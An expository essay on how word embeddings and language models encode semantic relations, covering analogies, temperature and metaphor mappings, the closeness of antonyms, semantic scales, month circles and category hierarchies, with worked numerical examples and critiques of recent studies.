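Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (September 2026) appear to give a much more favourable picture of derivation in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They used a looser condition than a constant offset. For each relation, they looked for two matrices, one to multiply the first word's vector and one to multiply the second's. The two results should add up to zero for related pairs and to a vector of length at least 1 for unrelated pairs. The error is the average squared length of this sum over the related pairs, so an error of 0 means that the relation is perfectly linear in this sense.

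They extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and tested GloVe and two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexical | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

They conclude that all three models encode inflection and derivation linearly, and that the newer models generally do better on the rest.

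The zeros are much less informative than they look. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so a pair of words, represented by one vector followed by the other, has 600. Each derivational relation has between 101 and 202 related pairs, about 125 on average, and 125 vectors can span at most 125 of the 600 dimensions. A matrix can send everything in those dimensions to zero and still give nonzero results in the hundreds of others.

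An unrelated pair, such as "able" with "unhappy", will almost always have some part outside the 125. Multiplying the matrix by a large enough number then makes the unrelated pair's result as long as the test requires, while the related pairs stay at zero. Vectors filled with random numbers would also pass, and so would real vectors with the pairs shuffled, provided each first word had its own second word. Fournier and colleagues' comparison, in which derivation scores 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, is therefore much more informative than an error of 0.

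The errors for the other relations also have a cause that doesn't depend on the vectors. Canada has English and French as official languages, while Australia has English but not French. Write $[c;b]$ for the vector of a country followed by the vector of a language. Then, for any vectors at all,

$$[\text{Australia};\text{French}]=[\text{Australia};\text{English}]-[\text{Canada};\text{English}]+[\text{Canada};\text{French}]$$

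The extra countries and languages on the right cancel. All three pairs on the right are related, so the matrix should send them to zero, which means it must also send the left-hand side to zero. But Australia and French are unrelated, and the test requires a length of at least 1. At best, the matrix can spread the error across the three related pairs, whose lengths must then average at least one third. Every such overlap forces some error, and a relation with many overlaps will have a large error.

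This fits the pattern that Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report. The error for the whole-to-part relation, in which many things have wheels and every car has many parts, is above 1 in all three models. For two-way opposites, which rarely have more than one answer, it is 0.33, 0.32 and 0.33. They also find that "Hindi" fits India better than "English" does, and attribute this to the looser association between English and India. But many countries share English and have different second languages, so the overlaps alone would produce the same result.

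The small differences between models might reflect something real about their vectors. Without a run on random vectors, which the paper doesn't report, there is no way to tell. (Random numbers did enter the test in one place, since GloVe has no vector for some words and the researchers made one up.)

### Water and degrees Celsius

An offset analogy requires the vector difference between the words in one pair to point in the same direction as the difference between the words in another pair elsewhere in the space. Saussure's proportions, such as that between *phēmí : éphēn* and *deíknūmi : edeíknūn*, require only that the pairs differ in corresponding ways within the language system, whether or not they share a direction in any space.

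In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named this weaker kind of correspondence *second-order isomorphism*. Two systems have it if the relations within one match the relations within the other, even if no member of one resembles any member of the other. Shepard and Chipman argued that whatever represents a square in the mind needn't be square, but it should resemble what represents a rectangle more than what represents a flash of green light. Representational similarity analysis tests for second-order isomorphism by listing the distance between every pair of items within each system and correlating the two lists.

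In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (November 2026), Cowley, Lau and colleagues applied the idea to words for water and to temperatures. They asked whether a language model arranges "icy water", "cold water" and "boiling water" in the same way as 1 °C, 8 °C and 100 °C. Their main model was Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters.

They built a vector for each concept from the model's internal activity rather than its stored token embeddings, because a phrase such as "icy water" has several tokens and each token has many uses. They took 72 prompts, each with one continuation that featured the concept and one that didn't. They averaged the model's activity over each set of continuations, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained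 no words for water.

They then computed *moves*, the differences between pairs of concepts in the same field, always from colder to warmer. Subtraction removes what the two concepts share, such as being about water. From 18 expressions for water, ranging from "ice" and "sleet" to "warm water" and "steam", they got 49 moves, each with a counterpart among the temperatures. The counterpart of the move from "icy water" to "boiling water" is the move from 1 °C to 100 °C.

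Within each field, they measured the cosine distance between every pair of moves, 1,176 distances in all, and then correlated the ranks of the two lists of distances. For example, if the move from icy to boiling water is more like the move from cold to hot than the move from cool to warm, then the move from 1 °C to 100 °C should be more like the move from 8 °C to 55 °C than the move from 15 °C to 35 °C.

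A small invented example shows how two fields can agree perfectly with no direction in common. Suppose that the vectors have four coordinates, and that the moves are these:

| Move | Water | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Icy to cold, 1 °C to 8 °C | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Cold to hot, 8 °C to 55 °C | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each vector from one water phrase to another is at right angles to the corresponding temperature vector (cosine 0), so "icy water − cold water + 8 °C" would be far from 1 °C. But the two water vectors have a cosine of 0.71 with each other, and so do the two temperature vectors.

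The real results followed the same pattern less neatly. In the tenth of the model's 26 layers, the rank correlation between the two lists of distances was 0.62 for both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some correlation would appear by chance, because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the words are. Cowley and colleagues therefore reassigned the 18 water words to the wrong temperatures 5,000 times. For Celsius, the shuffles gave an average correlation of 0.31, and 95 per cent of them stayed below 0.41. The agreement was above chance in all nine layers they tested and in two larger models, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 32 billion parameters.

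Corresponding moves were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07 for Celsius and 0.08 for Fahrenheit. Even within one field, warming had no single direction, since the average cosine was 0.16 between two water moves and 0.24 between two Celsius moves. Cowley and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a program trained to break the model's activity into thousands of separate features. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their twenty strongest features.

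I would give some weight to two reservations. Seven of the 18 expressions, from "icy water" to "boiling water", practically name a temperature, so part of the agreement is between two sets of words for the same scale. The vectors for numerical temperatures were also rather weak. When the researchers added each one to the model's activity to see whether the model would write about that temperature, only 40 per cent of the Celsius vectors reached a quarter of the maximum score, though dropping the weakest concepts didn't change the result.

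The shuffles are also a weak test of the difference claim. They show that the right pairing beats a random one, but a pairing that only swapped "cool water" with "room-temperature water" might do almost as well. Cowley and colleagues supplied the right pairing themselves, because trying all possible pairings would have taken more computation than they had available. They showed that the arrangement fits the pairing, but not that the pairing can be recovered from the arrangement.

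### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues then turned to subject areas that share no scale of measurement. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* that people understand some subjects in terms of others, as when someone attacks a claim or digests an idea. The researchers tested three such metaphors by pairing words of war with words of argument (*attack* with *criticise*, *surrender* with *concede*), food with ideas (*digest* with *comprehend*), and size with importance (*tiny* with *negligible*). The texts used every word literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault.

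| Metaphor | Word pairs | Layers above chance in Gemma | In OLMo | In Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance is size | 9 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument is war | 11 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas are food | 12 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The result for food and ideas is fragile. It stopped being significant in Gemma's tenth layer once the researchers removed a single pair, *swallow* and *accept*, whose vectors had failed the writing test. The other two results held up when they removed the weakest fifth of the pairs. The choice to compare moves also matters. When the researchers compared the concept vectors directly, size and importance still agreed, but in Gemma and OLMo neither of the other metaphors did.

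Cowley and colleagues stress that metaphors, like temperatures, agree in arrangement and not in direction, but their figures show slight agreement in direction too. The average cosine between corresponding moves ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, and at every layer it was higher than in 95 per cent of shuffles. The step from "tiny" to "huge" points slightly the same way as the step from "negligible" to "important".

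Professions gave the opposite result from the one Cowley and colleagues expected. They filled six roles in each of five professions, so that doctor, patient and clinic correspond to lawyer, client and law firm. In Gemma's tenth layer, the arrangement of roles matched significantly better than chance in only two of the ten pairs of professions, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching. With only six roles, the test has little power. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84 and still didn't pass, because shuffled roles often scored as high. Cowley and colleagues suggest that professions are too close together for their method. Vectors from two different professions had an average cosine of 0.70 to 0.78, almost as high as vectors within one profession, so other similarities may hide the pattern of roles.

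Yet in all ten pairs, corresponding offsets were closer in direction than chance would predict, with cosines from 0.25 to 0.55. The offset from "doctor" to "patient" resembles the one from "lawyer" to "client", the kind of regularity Mikolov and colleagues were looking for. Neighbouring fields may share offsets while distant ones share only an arrangement, but four analogies are too few to establish that.

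Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that a model uses the arrangement when it answers a question about boiling water. They suspect that similar arrangements make distant subjects easy to compare, but testing this would require tracing the model's computations. The method also requires someone to propose the analogy in advance.

For the difference claim, the temperature result comes closest to Saussure's proportions among these experiments. The vectors for "boiling water" and 100 °C have almost nothing in common, but each differs from the other members of its own field in a corresponding way. When the relation is grammatical, three words of a proportion are often enough to identify the fourth. For relations of meaning, the pattern of differences narrows the choice, but the strongest case so far still relied on the researchers' knowledge of which temperature belongs to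 ice.

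## Opposites: why hot lies close to cold

"Hot" and "cold" both describe weather, water and drinks, and they share so many other contexts that Harris's scheme, taken literally, would make them near-synonyms. Opposites are therefore the most obvious problem for the correlation claim. More text probably won't solve this, because a larger corpus also contains more sentences that suit both words.

An invented table of PMI values shows how the problem arises. The first three columns are nouns and the last two are verbs.

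| | weather | water | drink | burn | shiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| cold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| scorching | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The cosine of "hot" and "cold" is $27/36=0.75$. The cosine of "hot" and "scorching" is $18/(6\sqrt{18})$, about 0.71, because people seldom speak of scorching water or drinks. "Cold" therefore lies closer to "hot" than the near-synonym "scorching" does. "Hot" and "cold" differ only in the columns for "burn" and "shiver", and the three columns where they agree outweigh those two.

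### How close opposites lie

The same ranking appears in real text. In *Computing Lexical Contrast*, Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) took 1,358 pairs of contrasting words from WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as synonymy and opposition. For each pair, such as "agitation" and "calmness", they found a synonym pair ("agitation" and "ferment") and a random pair of similar frequency. They measured how much the words in each pair share neighbours and how often they occur within five words of each other.

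| Pairs | Shared neighbours (average similarity) | Direct co-occurrence (average PMI) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.064 | 1.47 |
| Synonyms | 0.056 | 0.41 |
| Random pairs | 0.036 | 0.03 |

Opposites come first in the column for shared neighbours, whereas synonyms would if difference of meaning always went with difference of distribution. The scores vary widely within each group, so they are weak evidence about any single pair.

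Linguists usually class antonymy as a paradigmatic relation, as Schulte im Walde (2020) does, yet opposites also tend to occur together, as in "either hot or cold", which relates them on the syntagmatic axis too. Direct co-occurrence doesn't single them out either. In the PMI column, a word's opposite ranks behind 3,559 other words on average.

Opposites also turn up among the nearest neighbours in pretrained vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five words closest to "expensive" in GloVe as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". The word closest to "east" is "west". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym–Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) measures how much the cosines of synonyms and antonyms overlap, using skip-gram vectors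 and 2,100 word pairs. A randomly chosen synonym pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen antonym pair about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### What people rate as similar

WordSimilarity-353, the usual test of word vectors, hid this problem. Its instructions told raters to treat antonyms as "similar", so it doesn't penalize a program for placing "hot" beside "cold". Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999* to separate similarity from relatedness. They took 900 of its 999 pairs from the South Florida association norms, so most of the pairs are related. They then had 500 native speakers rate the pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, "student" and "pupil" scored 9.40, "leave" and "enter" 1.38, "smart" and "dumb" 0.60, and "shrink" and "grow" 0.23.

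On WordSimilarity-353, one neural model reportedly correlated at 0.71 with the ratings, above the average agreement between two raters (0.61). On SimLex-999, the models Hill and colleagues tested scored between 0.10 and 0.41, well below the raters' agreement of 0.67. Opposites are only part of the reason, because pairs such as "coffee" and "cup", which go together without being alike, also lower the scores. The models also did better on adjectives than on nouns or verbs.

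In his 2008 article, Sahlgren had already answered the complaint that vectors mix up synonyms and antonyms. He argued that synonymy and antonymy are categories linguists bring to the data. A discovery procedure starts from text without assuming these categories, so it should find similarity without dividing it into kinds. He added that this undivided similarity is psychologically real, since people judge it quickly and without a definition.

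The SimLex ratings count against the psychological part of this argument. Raters put "smart" and "dumb" near the bottom of the scale, although the instructions never mentioned opposites. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the instructions steered raters towards synonymy, explaining similarity through synonyms such as "cup" and "mug" and contrasting them with related pairs such as "car" and "tyre". When Hill and colleagues had new people rate the WordSimilarity-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. But if people naturally counted opposites as similar, it is hard to see why the WordSimilarity raters had to be told to do so.

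### Finding the difference in text

Sahlgren's argument also assumes that text doesn't separate synonyms from opposites, as Miller and Charles had expected. But *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) reports that when Miller and Charles tried their sorting method on adjectives, people often confused synonyms but rarely confused opposites such as "strong" and "weak". Unless the sorters relied only on their knowledge of the world, the sentences must have contained clues that the usual counts miss.

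Early programs looked for such clues in fixed phrases. In 2003, Dekang Lin and colleagues discarded any pair that appeared significantly often in "from X to Y" or "either X or Y". They separated 80 synonym pairs from 80 antonym pairs with a score of 90.5 per cent, but they had chosen frequent words, which are the most likely to appear in these phrases.

Scheible and colleagues instead changed which neighbours to count. They reasoned that nouns would help little, because "happy", "sad" and "unhappy" all describe men, women and children. They expected verbs to work better, since a sad man and an unhappy man both cry while a happy man laughs. In the invented table, keeping only "burn" and "shiver" gives "hot" and "scorching" a cosine of 1, and "hot" and "cold" a cosine of 0. They tested this on 97 synonym and 97 antonym pairs of German adjectives, using a corpus of about 880 million words.

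With verbs as neighbours, a single cut-off on the cosine sorted 66.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. The best result was 70.6 per cent, when the program compared each word's synonym with its antonym and counted only contexts where both adjectives in a pair described the same nouns. With nouns as neighbours, the same set-up reached 53.6 per cent. Scheible and colleagues concluded that antonyms are no counter-example to the distributional hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong, since they reported the best of several classifiers and window sizes and still got about three pairs in ten wrong. But the result shows that text contains some of the information that separates synonyms from antonyms. The undivided similarity that Sahlgren defends therefore comes partly from adding up all the neighbours in one cosine, and not only from the text.

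Hill and colleagues found that vectors trained on grammatical links did better on SimLex-999 than vectors trained on running text, but Mrkšić and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still generally fail to tell synonyms from antonyms.

They therefore took the missing information from dictionaries. Their method, *counter-fitting*, adjusts trained vectors by pushing listed antonyms apart until their cosine is 0 or lower and pulling listed synonyms together, while otherwise keeping each word near its old neighbours. With 12,802 antonym and 31,828 synonym pairs, this took less than two minutes on a laptop, and "cheaper" and "inexpensive" disappeared from the neighbours of "expensive".

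| Word lists added to GloVe | Correlation with SimLex-999 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Synonyms from a paraphrase database | 0.46 |
| Antonyms from WordNet | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.58 |

Antonyms alone helped more than synonyms alone, so misplaced opposites account for a fair share of GloVe's low score. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar gain, from 0.38 to 0.59, by adding word lists during training. Neither gain supports the correlation claim, because dictionary compilers supplied the information about which words are opposites.

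### Opposites in recent models

Cosines from newer models have the same weakness. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, built a Turkish synonym graph from 15 million words and phrases. Raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites out, so they had to train a separate program on 843,000 labelled pairs. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared word2vec and GloVe with embeddings from Google's BERT and from OpenAI, and found that synonyms and antonyms had much the same distribution of cosines.

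Luisto also tried to sort the pairs by the difference between their two vectors. A linear rule, which gives each coordinate a weight and adds up the results, did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the vectors lack information about opposition. Opposition runs in both directions, which also defeats the offset method for analogies, and unless the pairs come in a consistent order, a linear rule does badly whatever the vectors contain. A small neural network doesn't have this limitation. On words it had not seen in training, it sorted 63.5 per cent of the pairs correctly with GloVe and 84.6 per cent with OpenAI's larger embedding model. So the vectors contain information about opposition that their cosines don't show.

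Antonyms and synonyms are easier still to tell apart in a language model's internal activity. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, gave three models sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad". They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict from this activity whether the two words were synonyms, antonyms, unrelated, or a general and a specific term. In Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, the probe correctly classified up to 98 per cent of antonym pairs and 74 per cent of synonym pairs. Antonyms were also the easiest relation to classify in the two smaller models, although cosines hardly separated them from synonyms in any of the three.

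Two things besides the words' meanings may help explain the probe's success. The probe reads what the model computes when both words appear in one sentence, which may differ from what the model stores for each word. Spelling may also help, because English forms many opposites with a prefix, as in "possible" and "impossible". Mohammad and colleagues generated 2,682 pairs from fifteen such patterns.

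### Scales between opposites

A structuralist can argue that a high cosine similarity between opposites is the right result, because words must have something in common to be opposites. The linguist Alan Cruse observed in 1986 that "hot" and "cold" are both positions on the dimension of temperature. Luisto quotes Lynne Murphy's later definition, in which antonyms share all their contextually relevant properties except one.

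The reply explains why opposites are close but not what makes them opposites. "North", "south" and "southeast" are also among the five nearest neighbours of "east", but only "west" is its opposite. But if the reply is right, the one property that separates two opposites should appear as a difference between their vectors, and that difference should also place other words on the scale between them.

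Psychologists measured words on such scales long before embeddings existed. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the *semantic differential*, in which people rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. Ratings on different scales were so correlated that three factors captured most of them: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found the same three factors in many countries.

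Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these scales in the input embeddings of Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. One reason to look there, given by Plisiecki (2026) in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, is that vectors that change with context mix meaning with syntax, punctuation and other signals. For the scale from cruel to kind, Kozlowski and colleagues took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and this average direction.

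They did this for 28 scales and 301 words and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The scales also correlated with one another much as they did in the survey. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlations between scales in the embeddings correlated at 0.82 with those in the ratings.

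Three components, each a weighted combination of the 28 scales, accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation in the embedding scores. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 per cent. One component ran from bad to good and another roughly from calm to excited, like Osgood's evaluation and activity. The remaining component, which Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy, ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery" and did not match Osgood's potency.

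The model's answers depend on these directions too. When the researchers moved the vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it kind. This side effect was larger when the two scales' directions were closer, reaching about 10 percentage points in the smallest model.

The results were weaker in Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, and the method works only for words that are a single token. The researchers also chose the scales and supplied the antonym pairs, so the embeddings show where "winter" falls between "cruel" and "kind" only after a person has identified those two words as opposites.

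This fits Luisto's results. No single direction represents "opposite of", since warm–cold and kind–cruel differ in different respects, but each scale has a usable direction of its own. These directions are good evidence for the part of the difference claim that says a word's value depends on its contrasts with other words. They are much weaker evidence for the word "only" in that claim, because the survey's evaluation component puts "graceful" and "peace" at the same end, though speakers don't confuse them.

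## Months, cities and kinds of animal

The months of the year have an order, like a scale from cruel to kind, but they have no ends, because January follows December. Karkada and colleagues (2026) asked whether counts of neighbouring words are enough to produce three patterns found earlier in language models. The models' vectors for months lie on a circle, their vectors for years lie along a curve, and a linear rule can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. With the closed form for word vectors, Karkada and colleagues could calculate the vectors directly from a co-occurrence table.

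### Why months form a circle

Their table covers the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. It counts two words as neighbours if they occur within 16 words of each other, and gives closer pairs more weight. They found that the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. "January" and "March" exceed their chance level of co-occurrence by about as much as "June" and "August" do, and the excess shrinks roughly exponentially as the interval grows. They call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged.

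An invented table for the four seasons has the same property:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. One is the pattern that scores spring 1, summer 0, autumn −1 and winter 0, which is a cosine wave sampled at four points. To multiply the table by this pattern, we multiply each entry in a row by its column's score and add up the row. The spring row gives 3, the autumn row gives −3, and the other two rows give $1-1=0$. The result is the same pattern three times as large, so its eigenvalue is 3. The matching sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue.

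Scaling both waves to length 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt3$ gives the word vectors' coordinates. Spring is at (1.22, 0), summer at (0, 1.22), autumn at (−1.22, 0) and winter at (0, −1.22), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

The same thing happens with twelve months. Give each month an angle $\theta$ on the calendar, 30 degrees from the next. In any month's row, the month an interval $\delta$ later and the month an interval $\delta$ earlier have the same entry, so their cosine scores carry the same weight, and

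$$\cos(\theta+\delta)+\cos(\theta-\delta)=2\cos\delta\,\cos\theta$$

The factor $2\cos\delta$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so summing over all the intervals gives $\cos\theta$ times a number that is the same for every row. The same argument holds for sines, and for waves that complete two or three cycles a year (the second and third *harmonics*).

How much each harmonic contributes depends on how quickly the association fades. For exponential fading, the size of the $n$th harmonic is

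$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},\qquad k_n=\pi n$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. With $\sigma=1$, for example, the first harmonic has size $\sqrt{2/(1+\pi^2)}\approx0.43$ and the second $\sqrt{2/(1+4\pi^2)}\approx0.22$. The second is about 0.52 of the first, and the third is 0.35 of the first. The formula assumes infinitely many evenly spaced words. The exact version for twelve months gives a second harmonic 0.54 the size of the first. However slowly the association fades, the second harmonic never drops below half the first.

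A plot of the first two coordinates therefore shows a circle, and adding the third coordinate bends it into a saddle. In the table of seasons, the third coordinate comes from the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which raises spring and autumn by 0.5 and lowers summer and winter by 0.5.

The vectors from Wikipedia match these shapes well, apart from "May", whose vector also reflects the verb. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they calculated the axes of the circle. The language model Gemma 2 can use context to separate the month from the verb. The distortion fades from layer to layer when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", but stays when the prompt is "May" alone.

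### Years and places

Unlike months, years form a sequence with two ends. The solution again consists of sines and cosines, but the ends change their wavelengths. The longest wave rises from one end of the period to the other, and the next one rises to the middle and falls again. Plotting the first against the second gives an open curve like a horseshoe, and the shorter waves add ripples. The Wikipedia vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow this curve, with kinks at the two World Wars, which many articles discuss.

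The waves also explain why a linear rule can read off the year. A straight line, such as the passage of time, is approximately a sum of waves, and each additional wave improves the fit. For evenly spaced words on a loop, Karkada and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that falls as coordinates are added. With 21 coordinates, at most about 6 per cent of the variation in position remains unexplained. They tested this on the years 1900 to 2020 by fitting the rule to 60 randomly chosen years, and the error on those years fell at about the predicted rate. On a two-dimensional map, the error may shrink more slowly.

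For geography, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states and a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states' centres. The model's leading patterns vary slowly across the map, and those in the word vectors and in Gemma 2 look similar. This is weaker evidence than the months provide, because the researchers set the model's two constants by eye and compared the maps by eye. They also discarded Gemma's first pattern, which picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as "New York".

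Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a much larger test on 39,585 cities and other places around the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used the same places to argue that Meta's Llama-2 has the ingredients of a model of the world. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name and fitted a linear rule to predict latitude and longitude from the average. The first column below gives the share of the variation among new places that the rule explained, and the second gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within a country.

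| Vectors | Variation explained (latitude, longitude) | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.06, 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54, 0.57 | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.23 |
| No vectors, only the average position of each place's country | 0.96, 0.97 | – |

Knowing only the country predicts a place's location better than any set of vectors does, and within a country the word vectors can hardly put places in order. Much of the information the rule uses is therefore which country a place is in. Barenholtz also looked for the words with vectors closest to eastern and western place names. The eastern words include British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the western words include "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Results for historical figures were similar. Word vectors explained 42 to 50 per cent of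 the variation in year of death, but within a century neither they nor Llama-2 could put people in a meaningful order.

This map is coarser than the symmetry account suggests. If association faded smoothly with distance, two towns in the same country should also end up in roughly the right positions. The most likely reason they don't is that text mentions a small town far less often than it mentions Ohio, and averaging the words of a name mixes in the words' other uses. When Barenholtz replaced the averages with vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, the explained variation rose to 0.79 for both coordinates. Half of the predictions were still off by more than 2,400 kilometres, compared with about 760 for Llama-2.

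### Erasing the link between months

The circle seems to depend on months occurring near each other, as they do in a list of dates. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all 144 entries for pairs of months in the co-occurrence table to 0, the value for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. This changed about one entry in 4.3 million. They describe the experiment as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the table. Deleting those sentences would also have removed some of the evidence linking months to the rest of the vocabulary, which their edit left unchanged.

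Karkada and colleagues then calculated vectors of 1,000 numbers from the edited table. They again left "May" out when calculating the axes, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the month vectors also came very close to the entries they had erased.

The circle depends on how many numbers each vector has. In the simplest version of the theory, where the table has no negative eigenvalues, vectors with enough numbers to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros, and the circle would vanish. Vectors of 1,000 numbers keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and those patterns involve far more words than the months.

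An invented example shows where the order comes from. Suppose that four months have entries of 0 with one another, that the same is true of four other words, and that the entries between the two groups are these:

| | snow | blossom | beach | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| April | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| July | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| October | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The dot product of the rows for January and April is $2+2=4$, and January and October also give 4, but January and July give only 2. These dot products recover the calendar order, although no month has any association with another. Factoring this table into two vectors per word, as in word2vec, preserves both facts. The input vectors of January and April have a dot product of 1 and those of January and July have 0, while the input vector of each month has a dot product of 0 with the output vector of every other month.

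Karkada and colleagues ran a real version of this example. They factored a small table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still at 0, and the months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. With 100 seasonal words, the reconstruction was very close to the original. Because they had picked the seasonal words by comparing vectors with the months in their known order, the test shows that such words are enough to recover the circle, but not that a program could have found them without being given the calendar.

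### Why the circle survives

Their explanation is that one hidden variable, the time of year, affects many words at once. Each seasonal word $i$ has its own time of year $t_i$, and it is more frequent in text about that time and less frequent in text about the opposite season. "Ski" goes with December, and "beach" and "hurricane" go with August. If two words are otherwise independent, the probability of finding them together is

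$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)]$$

where $K$ measures how far the two words' seasonal rises overlap. This quantity depends only on the gap between $t_i$ and $t_j$, so translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and needs no separate assumption.

The circle survives because there are many seasonal words. Suppose that the association between two words is 0.2 times the cosine of the angle between their times of year. With 1,000 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of $0.2\times1000/2=100$. Erasing the entries among the twelve months changes that by at most $0.2\times12/2=1.2$. The vectors depend on the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so they hardly move. The analogy between "king" and "queen" survived the deletion of their co-occurrences for a similar reason.

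This design is better suited than Sahlgren's to comparing direct co-occurrence with shared neighbours, because Karkada and colleagues removed one kind of evidence and kept the other, whereas his two tables differed in many respects. The months' shared neighbours are enough to order them, even without direct co-occurrence among the months. But the two axes depend on each other here too, because words become neighbours of the months by co-occurring with them directly, as "snow" does with "January" and "beach" with "July".

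The result gives less support to the idea that the two axes carry different information. Before the erasure, the direct entries and the shared neighbours put the months in the same order, so one could replace the other. They agree because month names such as "January" and "February" can fill the same position in a sentence and also tend to appear together.

### Plants, animals and finer kinds

Categories that contain one another form a tree. WordNet files "owl" under "bird", "bird" under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". Nava and Wyart measured the distance between two nouns by counting the steps between them on this tree. In Wikipedia, the average table entry falls with every step, close to the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$ for $d$ steps. The curve gives 0.57 for a word and the category directly above it, 0.17 for two words directly under the same category, and 0.01 for words four steps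 apart. Words with an entry of 0.57 co-occur 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, and words with an entry of 0.17 about 1.2 times as often.

Their example has seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Consider a pattern that scores "flower" 1, "tree" −1 and everything else 0. When the matrix multiplies this pattern, the two contributions cancel in the rows for the other five words, because each of those words is equally far from "flower" and "tree". The result is $1.97-0.17=1.80$ in the row for "flower" and −1.80 in the row for "tree". The matrix has multiplied the whole pattern by 1.80, so the pattern is an eigenvector.

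The split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue because more words take part. In the row for "flower", the entries for "plant" and "tree" add to the total, and the distant words "animal", "bird" and "fish" subtract very little. Calculated from the fitted curve, the four leading patterns are these:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.5 |
| Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.7 |
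| Flower against tree | 1.8 |
| Bird against fish | 1.8 |

Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits appear from broadest to finest in any regular tree whose entries are positive and fall with distance. Shorter vectors keep only the leading patterns, so they would separate plants from animals before separating daisies from poppies.

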